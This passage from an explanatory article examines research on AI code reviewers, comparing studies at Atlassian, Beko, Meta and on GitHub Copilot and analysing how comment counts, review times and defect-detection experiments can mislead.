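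The study does not establish why the projects diverged. Cihan and colleagues suggest that differences in how the teams work may be the reason. They also note that they collected much of their data around the summer, when many developers were on holiday, which could have lengthened waits and reduced the number of comments in some teams more than others.

The number of human comments at Beko also had little room to fall. Before the bot, reviewers averaged 0.31 comments per pull request, so at least two thirds of pull requests had none. The bot then left 3.65 per pull request, about twelve times as many. When the researchers asked 22 developers how many of the issues it raised they could have found themselves, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), ten chose 3 and six chose 2. People could therefore have found many of the issues, but judging by the earlier counts, reviewers would seldom have commented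 on them.

Pull request authors did act on many of the bot's comments, some before a colleague had commented. They marked 73.8% as "Resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had implemented the suggestion. This share is based on 1,408 of the bot's 4,408 comments, because Beko began requiring labels only in May 2024. It ranged from 55% in Project 1 to 90% in Project 3. The researchers acknowledge that some authors may have chosen "Resolved" incorrectly, and developers who have to clear a comment before merging have an obvious reason to pick the least controversial label. Atlassian's lower figure of 38.7% uses a stricter measure, counting only comments that led to a code change.

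### More comments after Copilot

Unlike the Atlassian and Beko studies, the study by Xu and colleagues has a comparison group. The researchers followed maintainers, the people who review and merge changes for an open-source project, in 3,937 public repositories written mainly in Python. Of these maintainers, 689 began using Copilot's reviewer between its launch in February 2025 and February 2026, and 1,902 never did. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design on monthly figures, comparing adopters with maintainers who had not yet adopted the reviewer.

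After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. Taken at face value, both increases match the added-work view's prediction.

In the first month, people opened many more pull requests than before. Their submissions then fell to the earlier level and eventually below the comparison group's. Pull requests from bot accounts rose steadily. Most of the 119 bot accounts were rule-based, and only 13 ran on AI agents, which opened 1.7% of all pull requests. People's pull requests also got smaller, with 14% fewer added lines, 16% fewer commits and 34% fewer files each. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors first welcome the quick feedback and then adapt to it by submitting smaller changes and leaving more to automation.

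Copilot's arrival was also associated with different merge rates, which the researchers express as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how fast maintainers merge two kinds of pull request that are still open after the same length of time. Maintainers merged human submissions that Copilot had reviewed at a rate 4.2% higher than pull requests it had not reviewed (hazard ratio 1.042). They merged bot submissions that Copilot had reviewed at a rate 21.5% lower (hazard ratio 0.785). If merge rates stayed constant, a typical wait of 24 hours would become about 23 hours for the human submissions and 31 for the bot submissions.

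The comparison group for both ratios mixes human and bot submissions. The 0.785 ratio could therefore mean that Copilot's review delays bot submissions, or that maintainers take longer over bot submissions whether or not Copilot reviews them. When the researchers accounted for the length of the change, Copilot's review was associated with a 15.7% higher merge rate for a change of average length. The difference was smaller for longer changes.

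### Whose comments the Copilot study counts

The 14% rise would be the best evidence that AI review makes people comment more, but Copilot may have written some of those comments. Xu and colleagues define the measure as the "number of PR review comments per PR checked by maintainer", which could mean the comments the maintainer wrote, or every comment on a pull request the maintainer checked, including replies from the pull request's author and Copilot's comments. They sorted accounts into people and bots, but they describe using this to identify who opened each pull request and never say that they removed Copilot's comments. Wessel and colleagues excluded bBots' comments from their count, and Cihan and colleagues reported the bot's comments separately.

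A few Copilot comments could account for the whole increase. Xu and colleagues add one to each count before taking logarithms, so the 14% applies to the number of comments plus one. Their average corresponds to roughly 1.2 comments per pull request, which the estimated effect would raise to about 1.5. GitHub reported 5.1 comments per Copilot review for early 2026. At that rate, Copilot would add the extra 0.3 if it reviewed 6% of a maintainer's pull requests. If it left only two comments per review in 2025, it would need to review about 15%.

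Human submissions became smaller, which makes this explanation more likely. A change that touches a third fewer files gives a colleague less to comment on, so we would expect fewer human comments on each change. People may have commented more intensively on less code, but a simpler explanation for the same numbers is that the tool posts several comments on each change it reviews.

Comments per pull request may also have risen because maintainers were active in more months. The study has one record per month for each of its 2,591 maintainers over 24 months, including months in which a maintainer reviewed nothing. Comments per pull request is undefined in those months, and the researchers probably entered zero. If adopters had fewer idle months after adoption, their average would rise even if they wrote no more on each pull request.

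The comparison group also doesn't rule out that maintainers turned to Copilot because they already had a growing backlog of submissions. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty with their reviews (a correlation of 0.16). This is consistent with the difficulty leading to the AI use, but it can't show which came first. If open-source maintainers did turn to Copilot because of a backlog, some of the extra pull requests and comments would have come without it.

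### How the same reviews can give opposite answers

Suppose a team reviews 10 pull requests a month and its human reviewers write 4 comments on each. The team then adopts an AI reviewer that leaves 2 comments per pull request. The human reviewers now write 3 comments on each, and the number of pull requests grows to 15 a month.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per pull request | 4 | 3 | −25% |
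| All comments per pull request | 4 | 5 | +25% |
| Human comments per month | 40 | 45 | +12.5% |

Counting only human comments shows a quarter fewer per change, while including the AI's comments shows a quarter more. Adding up only the human comments over a month shows that reviewers wrote more than before. All three results are correct, and the choice to include the AI's comments could by itself turn a result like Atlassian's into one like that of Xu and colleagues.

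Excluding the AI reviewer's account may not remove every automated comment, because bots can also post through developers' accounts. At Beko, two developers appeared to comment far more than anyone else, until the researchers found that bots had been posting through their accounts. Larger studies now sort accounts into more categories. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) read the documentation for each bot account in 207 projects to classify it as a rule-based bot, an older machine-learning tool, a language model or an agent.

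Even this does not catch AI-written text that a person posts under their own name. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, roughly four in ten developers had used AI to draft review comments that they then checked, and between 13% and 23% had let it produce comments autonomously. A count of "human" comments will include many of these comments, so it could stay level while people write less themselves. This is the opposite of the error that may have inflated the Copilot result.

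The choice of comparison can also change whether a study finds an increase or a decrease in human comments. Atlassian's main figure compares pull requests with each other, so it depends on which ones the tool comments on. Beko's figures compare the same projects at two times, so they depend on what else happened in between. The Copilot study compares people who adopted the tool with people who had not, so it depends on why they adopted it. If human comments were falling everywhere, a before-and-after study would show a fall even if the AI reviewer had no effect, while a study with a comparison group would show no difference between the groups.

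Reviewers have limited time, so if the number of pull requests grows by half and reviewing hours stay the same, each pull request will probably get fewer human comments, whether or not an AI has commented first. The size of the changes matters for the same reason, but according to Agarwal and colleagues, studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. Some changes may also get no human review. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread. Averaging comments over only the changes that people reviewed would leave out that drop.

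Comment counts also leave out the work that AI comments create. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they respond to AI comments on the pull requests they review, and 89% of those who answered said they check whether the comments are valid.

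## Whether approval comes faster and what the speed means

Checking an AI comment takes time even when nobody replies to it, so review times might reflect effort that comment counts leave out. Many teams and researchers report that pull requests close sooner with AI review, although Beko's took longer to close overall. Most of them measured the time from opening to decision, and for most of that time nobody is reading the code. A few experiments have timed the reading itself. In one at Meta, human reviewers who saw extra AI output spent longer looking at each change, but the total time from opening to closing did not change significantly.

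### Waiting, reading and rework

A pull request stays open while it waits for a colleague, while the colleague reads it, and while the author reworks it. Suppose the author opens the pull request with the endless retries at 10:00 on Monday. A colleague gets to it at 15:00, reads for 20 minutes and asks for a retry limit. The author pushes a fix at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the colleague returns at 14:00, looks for five minutes and approves it.

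Now suppose an AI reviewer points out the endless loop within three minutes and the author fixes it by 10:30. The colleague still arrives at 15:00, but approves after the first reading.

| | Waiting for the colleague | Colleague's reading | Author's rework | Opening to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 9h | 25m | 18h 40m | 28h 5m |
| AI reviewer, careful colleague | 5h | 20m | 27m, during the wait | 5h 20m |
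| AI reviewer, colleague who glances | 5h | 1m | 27m, during the wait | 5h 1m |

Approval comes 81% sooner if the colleague reads carefully and 82% sooner if the colleague only glances at the page. Only the time in the reading column relates directly to review effort, and it hardly affects the total.

Meta measures the time reviewers spend reading separately from the time a change spends in review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the company's measures. "Time in review" covers waiting and reading but excludes the author's rework. "Time spent", also called eyeball time, is how long reviewers actively look at the review page. "Wall-clock time" runs from publication until the change closes. Meta (2022) had earlier set a goal of shortening time in review, because engineers whose slowest reviews took longest were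 the least satisfied. It also tracked eyeball time as a safeguard, since a push for speed could encourage reviewers to rubber-stamp changes.

Few other teams publish anything like eyeball time, and some of the usual measures can improve without any change in what people do. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the first AI review typically arrived one to five minutes after a pull request was opened. If a team's "time to first review" includes AI reviews, it will fall from hours to minutes the day the team turns on the tool.

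An AI reviewer can also add to the author's rework. Xu and colleagues describe a pull request whose author went back and forth with Copilot for so long that the change grew beyond its original purpose. A maintainer eventually advised splitting up the pull request because it seemed "to attempt to do everything at once".

A short review can still be careful. Maddila and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s, when reviews took about a week. Porter and colleagues found that more formal procedures lengthened reviews without uncovering more defects. Perry and colleagues found that reviewers working separately with software tools caught as many defects as reviewers in meetings. Much of the time teams have since cut from reviews was probably not spent reading.

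### Shorter times reported by companies

Microsoft (2025) reports that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 10–20% across 5,000 repositories that adopted its AI reviewer. The company attributes this to authors fixing problems before a colleague is free and going through fewer rounds of review over small points. That would reduce waiting and rework, but the colleague might still read as much as before.

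*How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* reports a larger fall for one of Atlassian's own teams, whose cycle time dropped by 45%, or "more than a full day", after it adopted Rovo Dev. These figures imply an earlier cycle time of more than 53 hours. Few colleagues spend close to a day reading one change, so nearly all of the saving must have come from waiting and rework. Atlassian credits shorter waits. The 30.8% difference in its company-wide study, the closure times at Beko and the merge rates under Copilot also don't show how much time reviewers spent.

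Time savings are easiest to explain when no colleague has to read the change. RADAR, Meta's system for automatically reviewing lower-risk changes, can merge some of them without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the median time these changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. They also report that the median time from publication to closing was "over 330%" lower, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a fall of about 70% or 77%. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which might have closed sooner than others even with a human reviewer.

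Other studies also link faster merging with a lack of human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median agent-written pull request merged faster than the median human-written one in every month they observed, and fewer of the agent-written ones received any review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed fastest on average, most of them without explicit review. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, however, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of review, so extra rework is an unlikely explanation.

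### Three eras of review in 207 projects

Zhong and colleagues timed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three eras. The pre-AI era lasts until a generative AI tool that comments on the changed code first reviews a pull request. That review starts the language-model era. The agent era begins when an agentic reviewer first takes part. The dates differ between projects, and the researchers included only projects with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in every era.

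They then grouped the projects by how the share of AI-reviewed pull requests changed over time. "Gradual adopters" increased it slowly. "Early adopters" used language-model reviewers on almost every pull request from the start. "Agent adopters" used little AI review until agentic tools arrived, then adopted it quickly. To measure speed, the researchers divided the days from opening to the final decision by the number of lines changed, in thousands.

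| | Gradual adopters | Early adopters | Agent adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 207 projects | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Pull requests with AI review, language-model era | 8% | 91% | 19% |
| Pull requests with AI review, agent era | 36% | 93% | 76% |
| Days per thousand lines, pre-AI era | 8.5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Days per thousand lines, language-model era | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Days per thousand lines, agent era | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

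Between the pre-AI era and the agent era, time to decision fell significantly in two groups, by 2.5 days per thousand lines among gradual adopters and by 4.5 among agent adopters. Early adopters showed no statistically significant change, even though AI tools reviewed more than nine in ten of their pull requests. They had started as the fastest group, and the other two only caught up with them, so early adopters may have had little time left to save. The result is also consistent with something other than AI review having sped up the other projects.

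The language-model era gives another reason to doubt that AI review explains the faster decisions. Most of the fall among gradual adopters, 1.6 of the 2.5 days, had already happened by then, when AI tools reviewed only 8% of their pull requests. If the figures are averages, AI review alone could have caused that fall only by saving 20 days per thousand lines on each pull request it reviewed, more than twice the starting figure of 8.5. The same calculation for agent adopters gives about 18 days, against a starting figure of 10.4. The changes in the language-model era were not statistically significant, so they may be partly chance. If they were real, something else was speeding up decisions in these projects, and it may have continued into the agent era. The study has no comparison group of projects without AI review that could settle this.

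### One short comment from a human reviewer

Zhong and colleagues also recorded each pull request as a sequence, such as a human comment, an agent's comment, another human comment and acceptance, and sorted the sequences into ten patterns. Among gradual and agent adopters in the agent era, two patterns led to faster decisions per thousand lines than human-only review: an agent commenting first, and several agents taking part.

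In 75% to 95% of these pull requests, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and the human reviewer replied with a single short comment. In the researchers' example, an agent summarised a bug fix and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The pull request was then ready to merge.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the summary gave people a useful starting point and saved them some discussion. That would reduce reviewers' effort, but a reviewer who had read only the agent's summary could have written the same short comment. The example is also inconclusive, because the reviewer seems to have put effort into trying to reproduce the bug but approved the fix without having seen it work.

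The order of comments may also reflect how difficult a change was. An agent that runs automatically will comment first on almost any pull request, unless a colleague responds within minutes. If people comment first and an AI tool joins later, someone may have asked for its review because the discussion was already hard. In the language-model era, reviews in this order were slower than human-only reviews in all three groups of projects, and human reviewers left a median of four comments rather than two. The AI tool may have prolonged these discussions or joined ones that would have been long anyway.

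### Dividing review time by lines changed

Larger changes usually take longer to read, so it makes sense to account for size. But dividing review time by the number of lines overcorrects, because it assumes that a change twice as long should take twice as long to decide. If the typical change grows from 200 to 400 lines and every review still takes two days, the figure falls from 10 days per thousand lines to 5, and reviewing appears to have become twice as fast.

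Time to merge depends only weakly on size. Xu and colleagues' model implies that, among pull requests Copilot had not reviewed, doubling the added lines lowers the merge rate by about 7%. If each pull request's merge rate stays constant over time, the longer change would take about 7% more time to merge but 46% less time per thousand lines. *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity* reports no evidence that smaller changes are accepted and merged faster.

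Changes can also grow quickly enough to distort review time per line. Adams and colleagues report that the number of significant lines per human-written change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year. If review times had stayed the same, time per thousand lines would have fallen by about half. During that year, the share of changes that Meta's engineers reviewed within 24 hours fell. Shrinking changes have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues found a 14% fall in added lines, which would make an unchanged review time look about 16% slower per line.

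In Zhong and colleagues' own models, size appears to affect some of their results. Each figure in the table is the relative difference in the modelled chance of an outcome for reviews involving several agents, compared with human-only reviews in the agent era. A review is "slow" if it took at least the median number of days per thousand lines for its group of projects.

| Outcome | Gradual adopters | Early adopters | Agent adopters |
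|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review per thousand lines | 50% lower | 37% higher | 13% lower |
| Change of more than 500 lines | 29% higher | 60% lower | 54% higher |
| More than two days to a decision | 48% lower | No clear difference | 16% lower |

Reviews by several agents look fast per line where the agents tended to review large changes, and slow among early adopters, where they tended to review small ones. In the last row, which is not divided by size, the apparent slowness among early adopters disappears. The advantage among gradual and agent adopters remains, so dividing by lines can't explain all of it.

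Some of the shortening across eras is also real. The share of pull requests that took more than two days fell, while the share with more than 500 changed lines stayed flat. Changes could still have grown while staying under 500 lines, from 100 lines to 200 for example, and inflated the gains of 2.5 and 4.5 days. Decisions probably came sooner in many of these projects, but by less than those figures suggest.

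### Warning signs that count the AI as a colleague

Zhong and colleagues checked whether the faster reviews were also good by looking for "review smells", habits that earlier researchers had linked to poor reviewing. These include very large changes, missing descriptions and too many rounds of requested changes. Among early adopters, the share of pull requests with at least one smell rose from 83.6% in the pre-AI era to 91.6% in the language-model era, and was 88.0% in the agent era.

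The rise came mainly from a smell called "review buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An author who always gets the same colleague may hear only one point of view. But the researchers count AI tools as reviewers, so a tool that reviews every pull request creates the smell for every author, even if the human reviewers are as varied as before. In the language-model era, the smell became 26 percentage points more common among early adopters, whose AI tools reviewed 91% of pull requests. No other smell increased significantly in this group.

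Counting the AI as a reviewer can also hide the fact that no other person reviewed a change. Another smell, "lack of review", applies when only the author takes part. If an AI reviewer comments, the smell no longer applies, so a change can count as reviewed even if only its author has opened it.

Zhong and colleagues argue that relying on one AI model could narrow the feedback authors get, but these counts can't show whether it did. Time to decision and the smells also don't measure defects, so the study's conclusion that faster reviews did not bring better quality applies to the review process. It doesn't establish whether human reviewers missed more defects.

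### Pull requests that mention GPT

Collante, Abedu and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier kind of AI help to find out which part of the process had become shorter. For *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process*, they searched GitHub in May 2024 for pull requests that mentioned "GPT" and collected 25,473 from 9,254 projects. They used text patterns and manual checks to separate pull requests in which someone had used GPT for help from those that mentioned it for another reason. They then compared 1,367 merged pull requests in which GPT had been used for help with others of similar size and project age.

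GPT-assisted pull requests took a median of 9 hours to merge, compared with 23 hours for the others, a difference of about 60%. In the researchers' regression, which controls for the number of commits, lines and files and the age of the project, GPT assistance was associated with a merge time about 39% shorter.

| Phase | With GPT help | Without GPT help |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to the first response from someone else | 1h | 3h |
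| Exchange of comments after that | 3h | 24h |
| Last comment to acceptance | 1h | 1h |

Collante and colleagues call the opening phase "review", but it measures how long the pull request's author waited for a first response. They give the reduction in this phase as 33% in the abstract and 66.7% in the results section. The second figure matches the fall they report, from three hours to one. The largest difference, from 24 hours to 3, is in the exchange of comments, which includes waiting, reading and rework. No phase isolates reading time. They also leave out the time between acceptance and merging, which Kudrjavets and colleagues, whom they cite, found took up between 29% and 63% of a review's total duration.

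A more serious problem is that the two groups contain different kinds of changes. Every pull request in the study mentions GPT, so many in the comparison group come from projects that build GPT into their software, for example by connecting to OpenAI's service. The GPT-assisted group contains many small improvements, such as renaming a variable or tidying a function. Adding a new service to a product may need more discussion than renaming a variable, even when both change the same number of lines. The GPT-assisted group also includes only people who chose to mention using GPT, and some people in the comparison group may have used it without saying so.

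Much of the AI help did not involve reviewing, either. One author reported that GPT-4 had written 99% of the code in a change. The difference in merge times could therefore come from the kind of task, the way the code was written, or the people who mention such tools. It is weak evidence about AI reviewers that comment automatically, and even weaker evidence about how closely colleagues read the changes.

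### Two randomised trials of AI fixes at Meta

Meta's engineers ran two randomised trials that measured reading time directly. They were testing MetaMateCR, a tool that drafts a code change to resolve a comment left by a human reviewer. The author can accept the draft or ignore it. The tool is meant to save authors time, and the trials tested whether it slowed reviewers down.

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024. People were randomly assigned to get either fixes written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or no fixes, and both authors and reviewers could see the fixes. In the second trial, which ran from 22 November until shortly before Christmas, the fixes were collapsed on the reviewer's page, so reviewers saw them only if they expanded them.

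| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent viewing the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Time in review (waiting and reading) | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change when the fixes were visible, according to Maddila and colleagues' table. Their text says 5.5%, but it gives the same p-value as for time in review, so it probably repeats that measure's figure by mistake. Review times were longer when the page displayed more fixes, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected any. Engineers explained that they felt they had to check the AI's code before approving the change.

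With the fixes collapsed, there was no statistically significant slowdown, but some extra viewing time may have remained. A p-value of 0.66 for an increase of 1.24% implies a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 7% rise. The new layout did not seem to hurt authors, who applied fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% when reviewers could see the fixes too.

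These trials tested AI fixes, not AI reviews. Meta's reviewers had already read the code, found a fault and described it, so the tool could not save them that work. An AI reviewer that comments first might save human reviewers more time than its comments take to check. The trials do support one part of the added-work view, that people spend time on AI output they see even when nobody has asked them to check it. They also suggest that part of this time depends on page design, and that a team could reduce it by leaving the AI's suggestions to the author.

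Viewing time clearly increased, but the total time from publication to closing rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant. Studies that record only the total time could miss an increase or decrease of this size in viewing time.

Google's AutoCommenter experiment, the most comparable test of an AI reviewer, found no such increase in reading time. But the tool commented too rarely to give reviewers much to check.

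Even viewing time needs careful interpretation when AI comments appear alongside the code. If a human reviewer still spends 20 minutes on a change but uses five of them to check the AI's comments, only 15 are left for the author's code.

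## Whether human reviewers miss more defects

When reviewers have less time for the author's code, it matters mainly if the AI has missed serious defects. In the most direct experiment so far, from 2024, developers found about half of the planted defects whether or not they started from a review by GPT-4. The best current AI reviewers probably catch far more defects than GPT-4 did, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one of them, so it is unclear whether people now overlook defects they would have found without the tool.

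### How a pair can catch less than one person

Suppose a team's pull requests contain 100 defects. A human reviewer working alone catches 60 of them, and an AI reviewer catches 40. If the two check independently, the human catches 60% of the 60 defects the AI misses, or 36, so together they catch 76.

Suppose the colleague reads less closely because the AI has already commented, and catches only 30% of the defects the AI missed. That adds 18 defects to the AI's 40, for a total of 58, two fewer than the colleague caught alone. The colleague has to catch one third of the defects the AI missed, or 20 of 60, for the team to do as well as it did without the tool. In general, if the AI catches a share *a* of the defects and the person alone catches a share *h*, the pair does worse than the person alone when the person catches less than (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) of what the AI missed.

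| Defects the AI catches | Total if a person who catches 60% alone checks independently | Share of the AI's misses that person must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 84% | 0% |

A team is therefore most likely to end up worse off with a weak AI reviewer that people trust. If the AI alone catches as many defects as the person did, and the author fixes everything it reports, the number of defects caught can't fall below what it was before. The team can still miss defects that the AI overlooks and the person would have caught.

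The total of 76 assumes that the colleague is equally good at catching the defects the AI finds and the ones it misses, but both may find the same easy defects. Suppose the colleague alone would catch 36 of the 40 defects the AI finds and only 24 of the other 60. That is still 60 defects, but adding the AI's findings raises the total only to 64, even though the colleague reads as carefully as ever. A colleague making full effort would then catch only 40% of the defects the AI misses. To tell whether reviewers check less carefully after seeing the AI's comments, researchers need to know how many of those same defects reviewers catch without seeing the comments.

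Several benchmarks measure the share of defects that the AI catches, and the 2024 experiment measured the share caught by the person and the share caught by the person and AI together. The experiment's published results do not include the share of the AI's misses that people caught, with or without seeing the AI's comments, but they allow a rough estimate.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. All but one were professional developers, and the group averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version, which ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues in them. Most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted the program. The others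 were functional faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

The experiment had three conditions:

- **No prior review.** The developer started from the code alone.
- **An AI-generated review.** The researchers pasted the program into ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4, and asked for a detailed code review. On average, it named 42% of the planted issues.
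- **A complete review.** The researchers wrote comments that covered every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword them, and told the developers that a tool had generated them.

In the last two conditions, the comments were already in the developer's editor, and the developer could keep, change or delete them before submitting a final review. The researchers asked each person to review three programs, one in each condition, but not everyone finished. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

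| | No prior review | AI-generated review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the review provided | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time (mean; median) | 42 min; 37 min | 56 min; 42 min | 57 min; 50 min |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

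Developers who started from ChatGPT's review submitted longer lists but found no more of the planted issues. If ChatGPT names 42% of these issues and a person checking independently finds half of the rest, the total should be about 71%, but the reported total was 50%. If the developers kept every planted issue that ChatGPT had named, they found only about 14% of the ones it had missed. If they discarded its correct comments at the same rate as its comments in general, they found about 22%. These estimates are rough because they combine an average with a median.

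Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the developers, who barely looked beyond it. This is plausible, but ChatGPT may instead have named the issues that people find anyway. That would explain the whole result only if developers working alone found around 90% or more of the issues ChatGPT named and few of the others, which seems unlikely. The paper does not report how often unaided developers found each group of issues, a figure that would settle the question.

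Chance could also explain much of the shortfall. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the standard error is large. If developers had a 50% chance of finding an issue without the review, the results are compatible with a chance of about 33% to 66% with it. At the upper end, they would have checked the rest of the code about as well as they did without the AI, while at the lower end the review would have done real harm. The researchers warn that the experiment may have had too few participants.

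Tufano and colleagues report that AI support helped people find more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. They base this on ratings by two developers who had not taken part, from 1 for an issue that need not delay approval to 3 for one that should block it. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly with each other. "High-severity" here means the planted issues as a group, which included inefficient text handling and an unnecessary nested condition as well as serious bugs. The experiment therefore didn't specifically test whether people missed more of the faults that would break a program.

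The average final review had comments on a similar number of lines in each condition, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the same lines as each other. Together, they covered 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 covered by those who started without a review. Those who started from the complete review covered 407. If this happens in real projects, adding another colleague to an AI-reviewed change would lead to comments on fewer new lines than adding one to an unreviewed change.

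Some of this overlap comes from how it is measured, because developers who keep the same AI comments are counted as commenting on the same lines, wherever else they looked. A developer may also read a function closely and have nothing to say. The line counts are therefore weaker evidence of narrowed attention than eye-tracking recordings would be.

Reviews took longer on average in both conditions with prior comments, although none of the differences in time was statistically significant. Developers given the complete review averaged 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own from scratch. They apparently checked the comments rather than just accepting them, much as Meta's reviewers spent longer on changes when they could see AI-written fixes. There was no sign that an AI's review made developers hurry, and their confidence in their own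 reviews did not differ significantly between conditions.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has finished. This would keep the human review independent, but the reviewer would then spend time on faults that the code's author could have fixed beforehand. Supporters of AI review hope to save that time.

### Comments left by an earlier colleague

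Before AI tools arrived, researchers had already tested whether seeing one reviewer's comment distracts the next reviewer. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers each review one of two Java changes online. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type, or no comments. They asked participants to look only for bugs, not style or design problems.

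One type of bug involved null, a value that stands for missing data and can crash a program that isn't written to handle it. The other type made the program return a wrong result in an unusual case. In the first change, the null bugs involved values passed in from other code. Reviewers rarely check these values because they assume the other code already has.

| Bug left to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
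|---|---|---|
| Change 1: another null bug, like the one in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: a wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: another wrong result, like the one in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: a null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Reviewers were far more likely to find a fault they don't normally look for if an existing comment pointed out another such fault elsewhere. Spadini and colleagues conclude that earlier comments act as useful reminders and do not keep reviewers from noticing other bugs.

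The evidence that a comment works as a reminder is much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't make reviewers miss other bugs. In both changes, people who had seen a comment were somewhat less likely to find the bug of the other type. Overall, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of those who had seen no comment. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. The researchers argue that a larger sample would probably have shown only a trivial effect, but a loss of 15 points, as in the first change, would matter to a team if it were real.

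An AI reviewer's comments might help in the same way. If it flags one retry loop with no limit, a human reviewer may go on to find another. But the participants in this experiment saw a single remark from a colleague, which gave them little reason to think that anyone had checked the rest of the code. An AI reviewer checks the whole change, so people may assume that a function is sound if it has no comments. The experiment tested whether a comment directs reviewers' attention, but not whether they check less carefully when they believe the rest of the code is sound.

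### What experiments since 2024 have tested

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that gave people an AI review known to omit some defects and counted how many of those defects they found. The closest studies were about other questions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried a tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred to have the review first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show what people overlook after reading the AI's comments. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) concerns whether developers accept a suggested edit, not whether they find defects that no one has pointed out.

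In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 practitioners, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues found that participants looked longer at human-written code when it was labelled as AI-written, but scanned it about as thoroughly as unlabelled code. The label described who wrote the code, not who reviewed it, and the researchers did not assess whether participants found the faults.

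Records from real projects don't show whether human reviewers miss more defects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports flat revert rates at one company, and the study of a million pull requests by Zhong and colleagues has no defect data. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Of the most severe challenges the developers reported, this was the only one for which they offered no helpful strategy.

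The missing experiment would be easy to design. Some developers would review changes with a current AI reviewer's comments and others without, and researchers would compare how many defects each group found that the AI had missed.

### What current AI reviewers catch

In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT read a pasted program and answered one general request, without the codebase and tools that agentic reviewers now use. It listed 8.8 issues per program on average, several times the number of comments that GitHub's default tier now leaves per review.

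Benchmarks give very different figures for how much AI reviewers catch, largely because they count different things. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests. Each test fails on the original change and passes once the code resolves the reviewer's concern. They gave each change to four AI review tools, had a coding agent revise the code according to each tool's comments, and ran the tests. The tools passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and at least one tool passed in 41.5% of cases.

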